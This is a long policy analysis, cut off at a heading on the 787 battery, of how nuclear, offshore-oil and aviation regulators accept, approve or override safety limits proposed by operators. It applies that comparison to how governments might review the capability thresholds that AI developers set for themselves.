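# Regulator acceptance of operator-proposed safety limits in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and what it offers for AI capability thresholds

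## Who proposes a safety limit, who decides, and what the AI question is

In nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil and gas, the operator (a reactor licensee, an aircraft manufacturer or the company in charge of an oil platform) usually proposes its own safety limits, and a public regulator decides whether they are good enough. The operator submits figures, tests or a written safety argument. The regulator can accept the proposal, send it back with questions, or override it by imposing, tightening or suspending a limit against the operator's wishes. Since 2023 some developers of advanced AI models have also been writing their own limits, and governments have had to consider what to do with them.

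Operators propose limits first mainly because they know their systems best. They designed them, hold the test data and employ the people who understand both. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. That criticism led to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes a similar approach. Most of the conditions on a British nuclear site licence set goals, and the licensee writes its own arrangements for meeting them, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026).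 The drawback of letting the operator go first is that it usually also bears the cost of caution.

### Criterion, limit, method and evidence

Setting a safety limit involves at least four decisions, and different parties can make them. For a passenger lift, one decision is the limit itself, the maximum load shown on a plate in the car, say 600 kilograms. Another is the risk criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable, perhaps that the chance of the car falling in any one year must stay below some very small figure. The third is the method for getting from the criterion to the limit. An engineer works out what the ropes and brakes can bear, allows for wear and overloading, and settles on a number with a margin in it. The fourth is what evidence will show that the lift keeps to its limit, such as a load sensor that stops the doors from closing, a maintenance log and an inspector's periodic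 test.

A legislature could choose the criterion, a standards committee could choose the method, the manufacturer could choose the limit, and an independent inspector could gather the evidence. The manufacturer could also do all four itself.

Let p(L) be the yearly chance that the lift falls when it carries load L, and let p* be the highest yearly chance that society will tolerate. The limit is then the largest L for which p(L) ≤ p*. A regulator might object to a limit of 600 because it thinks p* is too generous, or because it thinks the engineer has p wrong, since the ropes age faster than the calculation assumes. It might also accept the limit but doubt that real loads stay under it. An inspector who finds the load sensor working has settled only this last doubt. If the engineer overestimated the strength of the ropes, the lift can stay within its limit every day and still be dangerous.

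Real criteria often resemble p*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Britain also has a criterion with no number, which requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They reach that point when the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. An edition of ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations*, since replaced, explained that in most cases nobody makes this comparison explicitly. The licensee instead applies established good practice,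 whose developers have already weighed cost against safety.

Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compared the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, while firms must demonstrate that their products meet it. The operator's freedom is mostly in proposing the limit, the method and the evidence, and it has much less say over how much risk is acceptable.

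### Acceptance, approval, imposed rules and delegation

Regulators have several ways of saying yes. The choice among them fixes what the operator may do next and who answers for the result.

Acceptance is a formal decision that the operator's proposal is good enough to proceed on. The operator remains responsible for safety. In Britain, for example, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) must accept an offshore installation's safety case before the installation can operate. Regulators do not formally accept every document they receive. According to HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, the 2005 offshore regulations also required operators to notify HSE of a new design at an early stage. HSE would consider the notification and comment on apparent gaps, but it did not formally assess or accept the design.

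The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes between items that must be "acceptable to" it and items that must be "accepted by" it. The agency explained in *Meaning of the Terms "Acceptable to" and "Accepted by"* (2017), a notice to its inspectors, that an "acceptable to" item does not normally need review before use. The firm must be able to defend it, preferably by citing a published standard or an established industry practice. For example, tightening bolts with a calibrated torque wrench is acceptable and tightening them by feel is not, though no official examines either choice in advance. An "accepted by" item must be submitted to the FAA before use. Acceptance means that the item meets the applicable criteria and the FAA has no objection, not merely that the FAA has received it.

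The FAA issued the notice because its own guidance had used the terms inconsistently. Even so, *Say Goodnight, Gracie*, a column in the trade publication AviationPros, described "accepted" items as ones a firm must submit for review but that need no specific acceptance, which is weaker than what the notice requires. A legislator who wrote that an AI company's limits must be "acceptable to" a regulator could easily create a rule that lets those limits go unreviewed beforehand.

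Approval gives the regulator more control over later changes than acceptance does. When ONR approves a licensee's arrangements, it generally does so to "freeze" them, in ONR's word, so that the licensee cannot alter them without another approval. The licensee still has the legal duty to comply and to operate safely. ONR can also require its consent before an activity begins. The usual hold points it lists for a new reactor include the first structural concrete, the arrival of nuclear fuel on site and the first sustained chain reaction. At each one, the licensee submits a safety case and waits for permission.

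An imposed rule is one the regulator writes itself. Federal law requires the FAA to prescribe minimum standards for the design, material, construction and performance of aircraft. ONR seldom writes rules in such detail, though it can specify how a licensee must do something, such as store radioactive waste. The regulator is responsible for the rule's content, and the operator for following it. If the rule turns out to be too lax, an operator that complied has a defence it would not have if it had chosen the limit itself.

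Delegation lets people outside the regulator act on its behalf. Under *49 USC 44702*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, the FAA may let a qualified private person carry out the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, and issue the certificate. Companies can also hold this authority. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, they typically perform functions that they would otherwise have to request from the agency. The FAA delegates because it does not have the resources to keep up with an expanding industry by itself.

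It is harder to tell who is responsible under delegation than under the other arrangements. The delegate represents the FAA's Administrator, and the FAA requires it to use the same care and judgment that the agency would. The FAA guidance *General Technical Administrative* quotes the federal definition of "approved", which includes approval by anyone to whom the FAA has delegated its authority. A delegate's finding therefore has the same standing as the FAA's own, and the FAA is responsible for supervising the delegate. The company seeking the certificate still has to meet the rules, and that company can also be the FAA's delegate. To guard against abuse, the FAA oversees delegates and can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason.

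### Capability thresholds and the question for a regulator

AI developers set out their limits in safety frameworks, which are company plans for assessing and reducing the risks of their models. A framework covers all of a company's most advanced models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues found that the early frameworks shared the same main elements: the company names dangerous capabilities, explains how it will measure them, sets capability thresholds and outlines what it will do when a model reaches one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or halt. For example, a simplified commitment might read, "If tests show that a model can give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, we will not release it until we have stronger protections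 against misuse and theft." Sixteen companies committed in 2024 to publishing such frameworks, and four had done so by the time Buhl and colleagues wrote.

All four parts of the lift example appear here, though they don't match exactly. The threshold takes the place of the limit, but crossing it triggers a requirement for safeguards. A lift must never carry more than its rated load, whereas a developer may build a model beyond the threshold if the promised safeguards are in place. The evidence is capability tests on the model and whatever shows that the safeguards work. The method is an account of how a given ability could lead to harm, and how often.

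The criterion is the part most likely to be missing. When Koessler and colleagues surveyed the field in June 2024, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, so it was unclear whether their capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues sketched the form a criterion could take. Under their example criterion, a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths would be unacceptable.

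Koessler and colleagues also describe how a criterion could produce a threshold. Let R(c, s) be the estimated risk from a model with capability c under safeguards s, and let R* be the maximum acceptable risk. With today's safeguards s₀, the threshold is the capability level at which R(c, s₀) first exceeds R*. The stronger safeguards s₁ that the framework requires at that point must bring R(c, s₁) back below R*.

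Estimates of risk from AI are highly unreliable, and a company that must show that its risk is low has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk criteria and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to ultimately set the risk criteria. This seems right, but in the meantime a regulator has to judge a proposed capability limit when nobody can yet calculate with much confidence how to derive it from the risk criteria.

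The question for AI is therefore what a regulator should be able to do with a threshold that the developer chose. Suppose that a company adopts the biological-weapons threshold in the example above. A regulator might demand evidence, in this case the test results. It might also question the method by asking why the threshold is set at "basic scientific training" when people with a degree in biology are numerous and easier to help. Buhl and colleagues would expect a safety case to answer that question, because they think it must justify the developer's framework as well as show that the developer followed it. The regulator might want to delay a release until it has accepted the answer. If the company later rewrites "substantial help" as "decisive help", only a regulator with something like ONR's power of approval could stop the change from taking effect.

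A developer could also grant a regulator some of these powers voluntarily, much as British nuclear licensees do. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) separates "primary" powers, six in all, which come from the licence conditions and bind every licensee by law, from "derived" powers, which a licensee grants to ONR in its own written arrangements. Derived powers have no statutory basis, but ONR likes them because they are flexible and can be fitted to the hazard. Failing to comply with a primary power is an offence, whereas if a licensee ignores a decision made under a derived power, ONR can consider using a primary one. An AI company that promised a regulator a veto in its safety framework would be granting something like a derived power. The strength of that promise would depend on the law behind it. Özcan described AI risk management as mostly self-governance, with government oversight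 relying largely on voluntary commitments, but legislation has since begun to cover developers' frameworks, to an extent that varies from place to place.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Statutes, regulations and official guidance establish what a regulator may do, but they are weak evidence of what it does in practice. The FAA's right to withdraw a delegation for any reason, for example, is not evidence that the agency has ever withdrawn one.

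Records of decisions are closer to practice, because they can show how often a regulator asks for more information, amends a proposal or refuses it. They may contain few severe actions. According to ONR's earlier licensing guide, directing a licensee to shut down an operation and revoking a licence were both uncommon, while most of the lesser controls were likely to be much more frequent. A low refusal rate may mean either that the regulator is timid or that operators withdraw or fix weak proposals before a formal decision. ONR encourages early discussion with licensees, but warns its inspectors that too much of it can lead a licensee to assume that ONR has accepted a draft.

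Accident inquiries give the most detailed accounts of how a particular limit was set, because investigators can compel testimony and read internal documents. They can trace a disaster to a wrong assumption in the method, or to a reviewer who never saw the relevant test. But investigators study cases that went wrong and rarely examine proposals that a regulator quietly improved, so inquiries alone cannot establish how often review fails.

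It is hard to isolate a procedure's effect from surveys of practitioners' opinions or from accident statistics for the years it was in force. In 2006 the head of HSE's offshore division, Taf Powell, wrote in the foreword to the assessment principles that incident numbers had fallen and that he believed the 1992 safety case regulations had played a significant part. He may well have been right, but the fall in incidents is not enough to distinguish the effect of the regulations from that of other changes offshore in those years. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, that critics think they can give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence either way.

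## Nuclear rules: technical specifications and how they are changed

Every licence to operate a power reactor in the United States contains technical specifications, which list the plant's limits, the equipment that must be working and the tests the operator must carry out. The licence applicant writes the first draft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civil reactors, reviews the draft and makes it legally binding. The company then needs the NRC's approval to change it. Much of the plant's design is outside the technical specifications, and the company has a good deal more freedom to change those parts.

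### From the safety analysis to the licence

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36) governs technical specifications. It bases them on the safety analysis report that every applicant for an operating licence must write (*Technical specifications*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). The report describes the plant and calculates what would happen in a set of assumed accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe. Those calculations depend on assumptions, for instance that the cooling water starts below a certain temperature or that a pump delivers a minimum flow. The technical specifications turn such assumptions into obligations. For example, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications will contain a limit of 1,325, according to the NRC's training text, the *General Electric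 Advanced Technology Manual*.

The applicant must also submit a summary of its reasons, known as the bases, for all specifications except administrative ones. The bases are not part of the specifications, so they do not bind the company as the limits do. They still matter in practice because readers of the manual are instructed to always check them before reaching a conclusion. A licensee can later revise the bases without amending its licence if the revision passes a test described below.

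NRC staff then review the draft, and the Commission may add any further specifications it "finds appropriate". Section 50.36 does not require the Commission to show first that the applicant's analysis was wrong. Once the NRC has approved the specifications, it attaches them to the licence.

Section 50.36 reserves the term "safety limit" for limits on important process variables, such as pressure, that protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity. Elsewhere the term can mean any value that an operation must not exceed. A reactor has only a few safety limits under 50.36, and "if any safety limit is exceeded, the reactor must be shut down." The licensee must also notify the Commission, find the cause and record what it has done to prevent a recurrence. It may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it.

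Most of a plant's specifications are milder. A "limiting condition for operation" is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run. If a backup pump breaks, the operator can usually keep the reactor running during repairs, and must shut down only if it misses the deadline in the specifications. Other specifications require periodic tests, set design features that matter to safety, or cover management and record-keeping.

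### Coolant pressure, from design figure to trip setting

A typical General Electric boiling-water reactor has a vessel design pressure of 1,250 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The engineering code for pressure vessels allows a brief rise to 10 percent above that, or 1,375 psig. This figure applies at the bottom of the system, where the water above adds to the pressure. Instruments measure pressure in the steam at the top of the vessel, where the equivalent value, 1,325 psig, is the safety limit. The limit that the operator proposes and the NRC accepts therefore comes largely from a code that neither of them wrote.

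Section 50.36 requires the automatic trip, which pushes the control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction, to be set low enough to correct the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. The trip has to act well before then because the rods take a few seconds to go in, and pressure can go on rising during that time. At the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, for example, the operating limits allow an average of up to 3.44 seconds for the rods to go nearly all the way in.

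The rest of the calculation is easier to follow with invented figures. Suppose the analysis shows that the pressure will peak below 1,325 psig provided the trip acts by the time the true pressure reaches 1,080. The operator cannot simply set the trip at 1,080, because instruments are imperfect. Say that the sensor can misread by up to 5 psi, and that the trip point can drift by up to 12 psi between one periodic test and the next. Adding the two errors gives a margin of 17 psi and a setting of 1,063. But the errors are independent and will seldom both be at their worst in the same direction, so engineers commonly combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

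m = √(5² + 12²) = 13 psi

The setting is then 1,080 − 13 = 1,067 psig. Even this 4 psi reduction brings the trip closer to normal operating pressure and makes needless shutdowns more likely. These shutdowns cost money and put stress on the plant.

At each periodic test, a technician measures where the trip point has drifted to. The allowable value is the highest trip point that still leaves the licensee in compliance. "Method 3" of ISA 67.04, an industry instrument standard, in effect adds the allowance for drift back to the setting, which in this example gives 1,067 + 12 = 1,079 psi. However, the test does not measure the sensor's error. A trip point of 1,078 psi would pass, but if the sensor was also reading 5 psi low, the reactor would not trip until the true pressure reached 1,083 psi, above the 1,080 psi assumed in the analysis. A stricter method first subtracts the sensor error from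 1,080 psi, which lowers the allowable value to 1,075 psi, so a trip point of 1,078 psi would fail.

NRC staff and the industry argued about this for years. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, gave its side in an October 2008 draft. According to NEI, the dispute began in about 2004 with an objection to Method 3, then moved to calibration, and then to which trips the requirement covers. Staff had come to think that the requirement could cover every automatic function in the specifications that limits either an expected disturbance or a design-basis accident, while NEI thought it covered only those that limit expected disturbances. NEI had sent the NRC two technical reports defending its position on methods and calibration, but the NRC declined to review them. In 2006 staff issued a written position that was nominally guidance. According to NEI, they then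 refused to take up an application for a power increase at the Monticello plant in Minnesota unless the licensee committed to following that position. In 2010 the NRC accepted a revised industry proposal under which technicians return the trip close to its intended setting after each test, and the licensee evaluates any channel that has drifted further than predicted.

The argument was over how to set the margin and what a test result proves. It lasted about six years, even though no one disputed the safety limit of 1,325 psig and everyone involved could measure pressure to within a few psi.

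### What belongs in the specifications

The NRC's problem by the 1980s was different, as the specifications now contained too much. According to its notice in the Federal Register (1995), they had grown since 1969 to include nearly every NRC requirement on reactor operation, partly because nobody had defined what belonged in them. Applications for amendments had increased several-fold. The NRC concluded that this paperwork had drawn the attention of staff and licensees away from the most important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety". In 1982 it had proposed splitting the specifications into two tiers and requiring prior approval for changes to only one, but it set the idea aside, partly because it could not work out how to separate the tiers.

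The 1995 rule drew it with four criteria. A plant must have a limiting condition for operation for anything that meets at least one of them:

1. Instruments that detect, and show in the control room, a significant abnormal degradation of the boundary that holds in the reactor coolant.
2. A process variable, design feature or operating restriction that the analysis of an accident or disturbance threatening a barrier takes as its starting condition.
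3. Equipment that is part of the main means of limiting such an accident or disturbance.
4. Equipment that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment (a calculation of how often combinations of failures would lead to harm) has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

Criteria 2 and 3 come directly from the safety analysis, and Criterion 4 is for things the analysis missed. A licensee could apply to move any condition that met none of the four criteria into documents it controls, as many plants have done with fire suppression systems. The requirement still applies after the move, but the NRC no longer has to approve every change to it. The criteria did not apply to safety limits, which staff wanted to leave unchanged because they directly protect the barriers.

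Operators have standard text to work from when they draft their specifications. In 1992, after long discussions with the manufacturers and the plants' owners, the NRC published improved standard specifications for five groups of reactor designs. Values that vary from plant to plant appear in brackets. An industry task force can propose a change to the standard text. Once the NRC has approved it, a licensee that wants the same change can cite the approval, which greatly shortens the review, according to the NRC manual. The operator's proposal is therefore often the standard text with the plant's own numbers filled in, which makes it much easier for a reviewer to see where the plant differs from others.

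General approvals do not always last. NEI complained in its 2008 draft that the NRC had approved one such change in March 2006 and granted it to two plants, but then told other licensees it could not approve their applications unless they met a further condition.

### Approving the method and leaving the numbers to the operator

Some limits depend on the fuel in the core, which changes every time the plant refuels, typically every 18 to 24 months. Each new set of values once needed a licence amendment. Since 1988 the NRC has let operators put these values in a separate document, the core operating limits report. The specifications still require the operator to stay within the limits and to calculate them by NRC-approved methods. The operator sends the results to the NRC.

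For example, Susquehanna Nuclear's *Susquehanna SES Unit 1 Cycle 22 Core Operating Limits Report* (2020) sets a minimum for the critical power ratio, which is the power at which a fuel assembly would begin to lose effective cooling divided by its actual power. A higher ratio is safer. At full power and with the relevant equipment working, the minimum was 1.32 if tests showed that the control rods went in at their realistic speed, and 1.36 if they were slower. If the valves that route steam around the turbine were out of service, it rose to 1.55. The company's engineers finished the report in March 2020, and the site vice president sent it to the NRC on April 7. The specifications require the company to send the report when it is issued, but the company does not have to wait for a reply.

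The company has little freedom here. The values have to satisfy every applicable limit of the plant's safety analysis, and the critical power ratio has a safety limit of its own. The arrangement also depends on a method specified so well that two competent engineers starting with the same core will get nearly the same answer. When a method leaves more to judgement, approving it gives the regulator much less control over the resulting values. Methods for deriving AI capability thresholds still leave that much to judgement.

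### Changes the operator can make alone

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee may change the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis report, or run a test not described there, without asking the NRC. It does need prior approval if the change or test would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. These include causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, creating the possibility of a new type of accident, and departing from a method of evaluation used in the report. The licensee makes this assessment itself, records its reasoning, and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

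A change that fails one of the criteria may still be safe. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, a paper for the Commissioners from the NRC's acting executive director, called the rule a "regulatory threshold" for when a change needs approval, not a test of whether the change is acceptable. The rule's purpose is to protect the basis on which the NRC granted the licence. Thompson described that basis in terms of acceptance limits, the values that the licensee proposed to operate within and the NRC accepted in its review. If no such limit was stated explicitly, the value the licensee had calculated in its safety analysis report became the limit.

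The rule was stricter in 1997 than it is now. NRC staff held that a change needed approval if it raised the calculated radiological consequences at all, or if there was even uncertainty about whether it made an accident more likely. Industry guidance let licensees skip review for some increases in consequences, and Thompson warned that licensees who followed it could face enforcement. The NRC later changed the wording to "more than minimal", which brought the rule closer to industry practice.

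The NRC was scrutinising the rule because of Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut. In 1995 the agency recognised that the plant had been refuelling in a way that its safety analysis report did not cover. The review that followed found that licensees had not kept their reports fully up to date and that the NRC had not made them do so. This weakened Section 50.59, which controls changes to what the report describes. If a licensee had modified part of its plant and never added the modification to the report, it could change that part again without doing the evaluation. Staff also found that licensees were deleting material they considered unnecessary, and that there was no policy on whether they could. Thompson still thought that the process preserved safety margins when licensees carried it out properly, and reported concerns about only a small subset of the cases they evaluate. This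 was the agency's assessment of its own system, but the paper describes the gaps openly enough to be fairly credible.

### Amendments, and limits on what the regulator can impose

When a licensee does need approval, it applies for a licence amendment. Along with the technical case, it submits its own analysis of whether the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration". Under 10 CFR 50.92, the NRC can find that there is none if the amendment would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already evaluated, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. This finding lets the NRC issue the amendment before holding any hearing the public has requested, but staff still have to review the amendment's safety.

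The NRC has less freedom when it wants a change and the licensee doesn't. The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, applies when the agency seeks to impose a new requirement, or a new interpretation of an old one, on a plant that is already licensed. The NRC must show by analysis that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this justifies the cost. It can skip the cost test if the change is needed for adequate protection of the public or to bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it judged some of its orders necessary for adequate protection.

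The Commission can therefore add whatever requirements it finds appropriate before it grants a licence, but it has to justify any it adds afterwards. This gives companies that have spent billions of dollars on a plant some protection from repeated changes in requirements. It also makes a mistake in the original review hard to correct unless the mistake is serious enough to threaten adequate protection.

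When a licensee applies for a change, staff get another opportunity to impose stricter requirements, and NEI accused them of exploiting it. One of its examples was an application to raise the power of the Browns Ferry reactors in Alabama. The licensee calculated that a fuel rod would absorb 234 calories per gram if a control rod dropped out of the core, which was below the limit of 280 in the plant's licensing basis. Staff instead applied a limit of 230, which they took from a staff paper in a journal and from unpublished internal documents. At another plant, staff responded to a request for a small power increase by asking the licensee to plan for 16 hours without normal electrical power instead of four.

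NEI complained that staff had treated guidance as a requirement at Browns Ferry and had used an urgent application at the other plant to press a new position. The second complaint looks strong, because the new demand had nothing to do with the request. The Browns Ferry complaint is less clear. The 280 figure was in 1981 guidance, and it would be odd to make a regulator ignore later research when a company proposes to run its fuel harder. The NRC later put 230 in its published guidance, which suggests that staff had a technical case, but the official guidance still gave 280 when the licensee applied.

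### How Britain divides the work

In Britain, ONR publishes numerical targets for risk and leaves the operator to write the limits. Its safety assessment principles give two levels for each target, an upper one that a new plant should at least meet and a much lower one that serves as an objective. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, the levels are one in 100,000 a year and one in 10 million a year. The targets are guidance for inspectors, not legal limits, and the ALARP duty still applies to an operator that meets the upper level. A standard condition of the site licence requires the operator to identify in its safety case the limits and conditions needed for safety, which are called operating rules. ONR can choose to approve these rules, after which the operator cannot change them without ONR's approval.

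The NRC also has risk goals, but the limits under 50.36 come mainly from analysing a prescribed set of accidents. An American reviewer can check a proposed limit against that analysis and the standard text, while a British reviewer has more room to ask whether the operator should have done more but less of a template for judging the answer.

### What the 2026 rules change

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to license reactors faster. The broadest of the resulting proposals came out in July 2026. Several of the major provisions summarised in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would change the inputs to the 50.36 procedure, but none would rewrite the basic procedure.

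Two of them concern 50.59. Licensees could use numerical risk results to show that an increase in accident frequency or in the likelihood of a malfunction is no more than minimal. They could also change their methods of evaluation without the NRC review that some of these changes now need, provided they adopt an "acceptable" programme for verifying and validating their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The second change seems more important. At present the NRC can let operators calculate many things themselves because it has examined their methods. Under the proposal it would rely more on the operator's programme for checking its own methods, so much would depend on how closely the NRC examines that programme before the operator uses it.

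The proposal would also change which accidents an applicant has to analyse. It would set numerical thresholds to separate events that the design must withstand from rarer ones that get a lighter assessment. It would drop the explicit requirement to evaluate a control rod dropping out of the core, the accident behind the Browns Ferry dispute, and let applicants propose a different accident. Applicants could also propose their own risk-informed or performance-based acceptance criteria in place of prescriptive requirements. Because the technical specifications come from the safety analysis, changing what the analysis covers would eventually change the limits. The NRC estimated that the whole package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

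Other provisions would restrain the regulator. The executive order calls for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC may demand design changes once construction has begun, and the July proposal would set them for plants that use a certified design or a manufacturing licence. A further proposal, in September, would update how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). This most likely means the backfit rule. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed November 23 for the final version, but it had also listed May for the proposal. The existing rules apply until the NRC replaces them.

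Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported that a separate July proposal would remove the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from the radiation protection rules while keeping the numerical dose limits. The phrase is closely related to the British ALARP duty. The rules would no longer use those words to require licensees already under the limits to reduce doses further.

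The rules the NRC has finalised so far are more modest. One from October lets applicants for commercial licences use analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, but it does not change the standard they must meet. In its statement, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), the agency stressed that applicants must still show that they comply with NRC requirements and must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety.

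In November the NRC announced a direct final rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts that Congress established to advise the Commission on reactor hazards. The February schedule had listed the project under the title "Rescission" of the committee's functions. The version described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) is milder, keeping the committee but concentrating its reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. This uses scarce experts sensibly as long as whoever sorts the applications can recognise when a routine-looking application contains a novel problem.

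## Aviation rules: the certification basis and who checks compliance

In US aviation, a manufacturer seeking a type certificate (the FAA's approval of a design) gets most of its requirements from published FAA rules, whereas a reactor operator drafts its own limits. The manufacturer still has a lot of influence, because it proposes the tests and analyses to show that its design complies, makes the first judgement of how serious each possible failure would be, and often employs the people who check the results on the FAA's behalf.

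### Which rules a design must meet

The certification basis is the set of rules and special conditions that a particular design must meet. It starts with the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies, under 14 CFR 21.17 (reproduced in the Aeronautical Repair Station Association's training sheets, *Regulatory Compliance Training*, 2026). For large airliners, most of these rules are in 14 CFR Part 25. If the FAA later tightens Part 25, the change does not normally bind a manufacturer that has already applied.

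This protects manufacturers from changing requirements, much as the backfit rule protects nuclear licensees, but the protection expires. An application for a large airliner is valid for five years unless the FAA agrees at the outset to a longer period. An applicant that misses the deadline can ask for an extension, but must then meet the rules in force on a date no more than five years before it receives the certificate.

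Under 14 CFR 21.16, if a "novel or unusual" design feature makes the existing rules inadequate, the FAA writes a special condition, which is an extra rule for that design. Novelty is judged against the existing rules, so a feature that is common in service can still need a special condition. Under *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an FAA order to its staff, a special condition may only establish the level of safety that the existing rules intended, and staff may not use one to raise the standard for ordinary features. Staff must issue the condition even if the applicant volunteers to comply, so that the certification basis records exactly what the design had to meet.

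The FAA can also make a finding of equivalent safety when a design doesn't meet the letter of a rule but compensates in some other way. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026), a catalogue of design features likely to need special treatment, lists a single switch for both landing lights as a design that needs such a finding. The FAA publishes a memorandum explaining why it considers the alternative as safe as what the rule requires.

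An exemption goes further and permits noncompliance with a particular rule. The same list includes interior doors between passenger compartments, which can slow an evacuation. Under the older version of the relevant rule, the FAA has granted exemptions only for privately operated aircraft. Another entry concerns failures that leave an engine producing more thrust than the pilots commanded. The FAA says an exemption may be in the public interest if an applicant has done everything practical and still cannot demonstrate full compliance, so the agency sometimes relaxes its own rules to fit what manufacturers can build.

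### How changed designs keep older rules

A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft usually applies to amend its type certificate. It needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning.

Under the changed-product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, an amended design must generally meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer can keep the older rules if the change is not significant. Even for a significant change, the manufacturer can keep them for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, and wherever meeting the newer rule would be impractical or would add little to safety. A change is significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

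Part 25, for example, now requires fuel tank vents to be designed to stop an external fire from travelling through them and exploding the tank. Every applicant for a new type certificate must meet this rule, but a manufacturer amending an older certificate must meet it only if the change is significant and affects compliance with the rule, and if no exception applies. Where the older rules would otherwise apply, the FAA warns that it may still find them inadequate and require a later version.

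There is a reasonable case for these exceptions. An old design has a service record that a new one lacks, and a manufacturer might skip a modest safety improvement if it meant recertifying the whole aircraft. But a long series of amendments can keep old rules in force for decades. The 737 MAX, for instance, was approved in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967.

### Issue papers and the means of compliance

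The FAA records the certification basis in an issue paper called G-1. This paper lists the applicable rules and the version of each, along with special conditions, findings of equivalent safety and exemptions, and it must include the reasons for the selection. The FAA uses issue papers to formally record significant questions in a project. Staff used to handle such questions in conversations and letters, and many remained unresolved until late in the project without anyone realising.

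A second paper, G-2, contains the compliance checklist. For each rule in the certification basis, it lists the applicant's proposed means of compliance, such as a flight test, laboratory test or calculation. If the applicant chooses a method from the FAA's published guidance, the project team notes it in the file. An unusual method gets its own paper, and these are the most common type of issue paper.

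The FAA's order includes a sample about titanium engine mounts. Part 25 requires the mounts to withstand fire, and the regulations define "fireproof" by comparison with steel, but titanium may not carry loads as well as steel when hot. In the sample, the FAA takes the position that the applicant must hold a test flame of 2,000 degrees on the structure for 15 minutes. For the first five minutes, the mounts must carry the highest loads expected in flight. After that, the applicant may assume that the crew has shut down the engine and apply smaller loads. The applicant can use validated calculations for part of the work. The order instructs staff to make compliance possible "without dictating design", so the FAA does not tell the manufacturer to use steel, but it does specify the test in some detail. When a method is unsettled, the FAA has considerable influence over the means of compliance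 as well as the rule.

An issue paper can have up to four stages. In stage 1, FAA staff state the issue and its background. In stage 2 they add the FAA's position, and in stage 3 the applicant's reply, usually word for word. Stage 4 is the conclusion. Many papers start at stage 2, and when the applicant asks for a finding of equivalent safety, the applicant's position comes first. At the time of the order, the FAA office responsible for the type of aircraft had to sign every version that went to the applicant. It mainly compared the paper with similar ones from other projects, so that manufacturers with the same problem would get the same answer.

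FAA staff try to reach agreement with the applicant, but the agency can write the conclusion without it. The applicant can then ask the FAA to reconsider, preferably with new information. If the applicant does not meet the conclusion, the project stays open and the FAA does not issue the certificate. Overriding an applicant is therefore easy for the FAA, which only has to withhold its approval. The exchange is mostly private, because the FAA treats unfinished papers as exempt from disclosure and lets the applicant ask it to remove proprietary details from finished ones.

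### The 787 battery, from proposal to special condition

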